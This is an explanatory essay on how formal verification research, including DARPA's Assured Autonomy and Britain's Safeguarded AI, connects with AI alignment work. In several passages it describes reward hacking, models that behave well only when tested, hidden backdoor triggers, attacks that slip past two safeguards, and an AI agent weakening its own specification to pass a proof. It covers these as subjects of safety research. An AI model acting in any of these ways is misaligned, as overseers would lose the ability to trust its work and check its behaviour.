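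Russell and colleagues wrote a verification theorem in the form used for neural networks: if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behavior satisfies ψ. A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is not what people wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, which it can do by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

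Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five problems for experiments, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess instead of removing it.
- Scalable oversight: its designers know what they want but cannot afford to check every action.
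- Safe exploration: it has to experiment while learning, and some experiments are dangerous.
- Distributional shift: it moves from an office to a factory and misjudges what is safe there.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems, the last two of which were safe exploration and distributional shift. A year later, Neema asked for work on both in his briefing for Assured Autonomy. These two problems can arise even when designers have specified the right objective. Assured Autonomy took its safety goals as given, so it had little use for research on wrong objectives.

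Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that for modern machine learning "formal verification is often not feasible". Eight months later, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex and used it to prove properties of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Formal verification was still often not feasible for large networks.

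They also described a gap that Assured Autonomy later worked on. Reachability analysis can keep a system within reach of a safe fallback, and other methods can detect unfamiliar inputs, but as far as they knew, nobody had combined the two. Vanderbilt's monitors and backup controllers roughly do so. There is no documented evidence that DARPA took the idea from this agenda, and engineers already had the Simplex architecture as a starting point.

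Formal methods researchers' engagement with alignment work is easier to document than the reverse. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper for a June 2016 workshop on AI safety and control. The 2017 version cites both agendas and presents formal methods as complementing the view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A research center partly sponsored by DARPA paid for part of the work.

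Jacob Steinhardt's work also connects alignment and verification. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and then, with Raghunathan and Liang, developed one of the first methods for training image classifiers with provable robustness. Philanthropies concerned with AI risk, not a defense agency, supported that work.

### The same goal without the proofs

By early 2018, alignment researchers were discussing Reluplex and Steinhardt's method as possible ways to rule out catastrophic failures. They wanted worst-case guarantees because good average behavior is not enough if a single failure can do irreversible damage. They saw the size of the networks and the lack of a specification as obstacles to getting these guarantees from verification.

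Network size looked like the smaller problem, because developers can train a network to be easier to verify, and a property is easier to prove if the network satisfies it by a wide margin. The specification problem looked nearly insurmountable. One proposal was to train a slow model that reliably judges behavior as a careful human overseer would, and then prove that a faster model never does anything the slow one would reject. But this leaves the problem of showing that the slow model is trustworthy. Verification could also take very long, since a verifier that had to consult human judges a million times, at one minute per judgment, would need almost two years.

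Researchers therefore kept the goal and tried other methods. Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, separated acceptable behavior, which a model must show every time, from good performance, which it needs only on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI, adopts this distinction. The Simplex architecture divides the work similarly, with the neural network providing the performance and the monitor and backup enforcing the limits.

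In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Relaxed adversarial training makes the search easier by letting the adversary describe a kind of situation instead of producing an input. This resembles over-approximation, because the description may also cover situations that no real input would produce.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an experiment in which one model suggested ways to continue a story and a classifier had to filter out any continuation in which someone gets hurt. People searched for the classifier's mistakes, some with the help of a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on the mistakes found. "Nobody gets hurt" is a clear instruction to a person but not a condition on tokens, so human judgment took the place of ψ. As with the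 search for failures in TaxiNet, nobody could show that the searchers had found every mistake.

### Did the defense programs miss alignment?

Military funding arguably drew verification research away from the problems that matter for alignment. The best reason to think so is that a proof needs a written specification, and developers cannot write down what they intend a language model to do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for giving advanced AI mathematical safety guarantees, uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice to illustrate the difficulty of specifying safety. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful does not help much, because nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. An easier measure can replace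 harm, but a system that optimizes the measure may find cases where it scores well and still causes harm.

Specifications can still cover narrow harms. The complete specification in BEAVER's privacy test, by Wadhwa and colleagues, was that the response must not contain an address from a given list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. As they point out, most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, but training can tolerate more errors in it. A definition of harm that is wrong in 5% of cases may still help to train a useful assistant, at least until the model learns to exploit the errors. A proof based on the same definition would certify those errors.

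A proof also needs a model of the environment, and a chatbot's environment consists mostly of people. Seshia and colleagues had already faced this problem with self-driving cars. A model that lets other drivers do anything produces too many false alarms for verification to be useful, while a model learned from data depends on how good the data are. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They propose assuming only that people will act in one of the many ways the model allows, and proving safety for all of them.

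This works well when a machine can protect itself against the worst that people might do. A car can keep enough distance to stop however hard the driver in front brakes. It works badly for a chatbot, which could hardly answer anything if the proof had to hold for every possible user, because someone could use almost any useful answer to cause harm. For example, a poisoner could learn what to mix from a warning not to combine bleach with ammonia.

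The third complaint is that verification research sought guarantees for parts of a system, while alignment researchers worry about the goals of the whole system. This is only partly true of the defense programs. Many of the proofs covered single networks, but Assured Autonomy sought guarantees for whole vehicles, in line with Seshia and colleagues' advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests cannot easily rule out a system that behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. Proof has an advantage here because a proof over every input covers those on which the system would misbehave, whatever its motives. They also mention that someone could hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. A sound verifier would not wrongly declare such a model safe, but it might never finish checking it.

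A program designed in 2017 could hardly have targeted chatbots that did not exist yet. But DARPA could have funded work on controllers that exploit badly written goals, since Russell and colleagues and Amodei and colleagues had already described the problem of wrong objectives using simple robots. Timing is an even weaker excuse for the ANSR solicitation of June 2022, in which DARPA considered large language models and decided against them.

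The specification problem is therefore the strongest part of the argument, and it is not specific to military research. A civilian program that wanted proofs would have faced it too, and probably would also have started with machines whose failures are easy to define.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* brings the two fields together most directly. Its 17 authors include alignment researchers as well as Seshia, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex and Marabou teams, and Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples. They define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

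Formally, the world model takes a state s and an action a and returns

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system observes.

It returns a set because sometimes nobody knows the right probabilities, and the guarantee then has to hold for all the candidates. Suppose a car fails to stop in 10% of emergencies on ice and 0.01% on dry road, and all that is known about ice is that it affects at most 2% of emergencies. The worst case is

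0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.21%,

so the verifier can guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.21%, even though the true rate may be much lower.

The components correspond closely to those of Assured Autonomy:

| Component | Assured Autonomy | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | physics of one vehicle, plus simulators | every effect relevant to the specification, including effects on people |
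| Specification | stated goals for a vehicle, such as avoiding collisions | anything from narrow rules to definitions of harm, ideally chosen by public deliberation |
| Verifier | proofs, simulations and tests, combined in an assurance case | a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computation |
| During operation | monitors check assumptions and a backup takes over | monitors check the world model and a backup takes over |

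The largest difference is in the world model. Neema could ask for a model of a ship and the vessels around it. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples as ambitious as an AI that stabilizes the climate, whose world model would have to cover the atmosphere and the ecosystems that depend on it.

They also propose that the verifier approve every output before it reaches the world. The verifier can then check one plan at a time without needing to understand the network that produced it. They compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. A program can easily check that a move is legal without knowing why a grandmaster chose it, though checking that a plan is harmless is much harder.

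Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. They place hand-built world models near the top of the world-model scale, and their examples include Fremont and colleagues' study of TaxiNet and Ivanov and colleagues' verified racing car. Both studies are part of the research around Assured Autonomy, so these citations directly link the military program to an alignment agenda.

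The ranking seems generous, because it puts hand-built models level with or above models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The racing car's model, for example, left out the reflective surfaces that later confused the car's sensor. On the scale for verifiers, the TaxiNet search would count as automated testing, well below the level that Dalrymple and colleagues require for strong guarantees.

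Other similarities are better explained by older work that both groups drew on. Seshia and colleagues recommended Simplex, a design older than both programs, in their own paper. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part architecture to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. Four of them say that, at Britain's Bletchley summit on AI safety, they recognized how similar their agendas were. The methods thus draw substantially on verification research, but the ambition to cover AI in general came from people worried about advanced AI.

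### Can a proof cover the physical world?

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a prover to work from. Even if they did, Dickson argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI system acting in the world.

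Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. They would include uncertainty in the world model, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one. For example, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The guarantee stays strong over many steps only if ε is very small. With ε = 0.1%, the formula gives a guarantee of 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The value of ε must also be trustworthy, and it has to come from outside the proof.

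They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

Their boldest reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, so a model could be accurate enough for an attack and still be inadequate for a proof.

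Dickson's objection is strongest where the harm depends on biology or human behavior. It matters less for a DNA synthesizer that must refuse sequences on a fixed list, because checking a sequence against the list only requires comparing symbols. A proof that the synthesizer refuses every listed sequence would not show that the list contains every dangerous one.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

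Dalrymple led a program that tried to apply these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modeled on DARPA. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the program's budget at £59 million. The program originally aimed to build "gatekeepers" that would let a powerful AI system act only when its output came with a safety guarantee. The intended applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

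In November 2025, the program canceled the competition for an £18 million machine learning project, which made up about 30% of the program's budget. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than expected, so commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to develop. The money went to mathematical tools instead.

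In May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to use AI agents to verify software and other critical systems, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple remains an adviser.

ARIA accepts proposals from teams that want to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team then tries to break into the software. Ammann expects the program to end in late 2027.

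This is a considerable retreat from the original aim, which was for the gatekeeper to guarantee how an AI system behaves. The new program instead uses AI to guarantee the software that others depend on. Secure software can limit the damage from a misaligned or misused AI, but it does not make that AI pursue what people want.

The new direction also brings the program close to HACMS, which Dalrymple and Ammann both cite as the precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive, although her predecessor approved the cancellation. The clearest military influence on this alignment program therefore comes from HACMS's work on hand-written software rather than from Assured Autonomy.

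### Heuristic arguments and compact proofs

Other alignment researchers started from the limits of proof and looked for something weaker or shorter. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity step by step and can change when someone points out a relevant fact. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described the central idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Unless there is a reason to think that two quantities are related, one assumes that

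average of XY = average of X × average of Y.

For example, in the two-input network that illustrated Reluplex, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the inputs are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, each neuron's average output is 1/6, so the default estimate for the average of their product is 1/36, or about 0.03. If somebody then notices that the two neurons are never active together, the estimate drops to 0. With plain intervals, one could prove only that the product lies between 0 and 1.

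Presuming independence appeals to alignment researchers as a way to estimate rare failures. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. Both might miss the same requests, so these rates alone don't prove that fewer than one in 1,000 gets past both. Presuming that the misses are independent gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then finds a disguise that defeats both safeguards, and one dangerous request in 2,000 uses it, the estimate rises to about one in 2,000.

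The first estimate in this example was 500 times too low, and an attacker would look for a disguise that defeats both safeguards. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a general method could accept the good arguments of this kind and reject the misleading ones.

Compact proofs keep the certainty of proof but use an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with small transformers that had to pick the largest number from a list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, a computer can check all 64⁴ inputs (roughly 17 million), and that check is a complete proof. With ten places there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to check one by one.

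A shorter proof relies on how the transformer works. The transformer attends most to the largest number and then copies the number it attends to. A program can check these steps separately, largely by comparing pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64² = 4,096.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers. Each strategy produced a guaranteed minimum for the transformer's accuracy. More faithful explanations of the network gave better guarantees, so the guarantees can be used to measure how good an explanation is. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up, as errors do in bound propagation.

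Neither approach has a documented link to Assured Autonomy. Both address problems that the program's researchers also faced, such as losing track of relations between neurons and accumulating errors, but this suggests a common difficulty more than borrowing.

### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which removes an obstacle that shaped the military programs. The safety proof for the Army's MRZR vehicle took several person-months, and Ammann notes that proof effort has historically grown quickly with system size. If AI agents do most of that work, engineers could verify much more software than HACMS did.

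Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. The same applies to other kinds of certificate. Take the controller that multiplies the state x by 0.9 at every step, and consider the function

V(x) = x².

Each step multiplies V by 0.81, so x can never move further from zero. One line of algebra confirms this, and no errors accumulate. Finding such a function for a complicated machine is hard, but AI systems can search for one, and Ammann's program plans to store and check such certificates on a large scale.

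Reducing the human labor needed to write proofs will help most where that labor was the obstacle. It will help less with a large neural network that has no simple reason for being safe. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete whether a person or a machine writes the proof, and an unsafe network has no valid safety proof.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose an AI agent must write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is short. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. In 2025, Dalrymple said that a proof checker gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. That is true of checking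 a program against its specification, but a proof checker would still accept the empty-list program, because it meets this specification in all cases.

As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help examine them, but Ammann acknowledges that how much it helps depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An agent that writes the program, the specification and the proof could make its task easier by weakening the specification.

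Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems look for cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. The collision rules for ships, for instance, require a change of course large enough for another ship to notice. An AI could find encounters in which a 20-degree turn meets one definition of "large enough" but not another, and show them to experienced sailors, who would still have to decide which definition is right.
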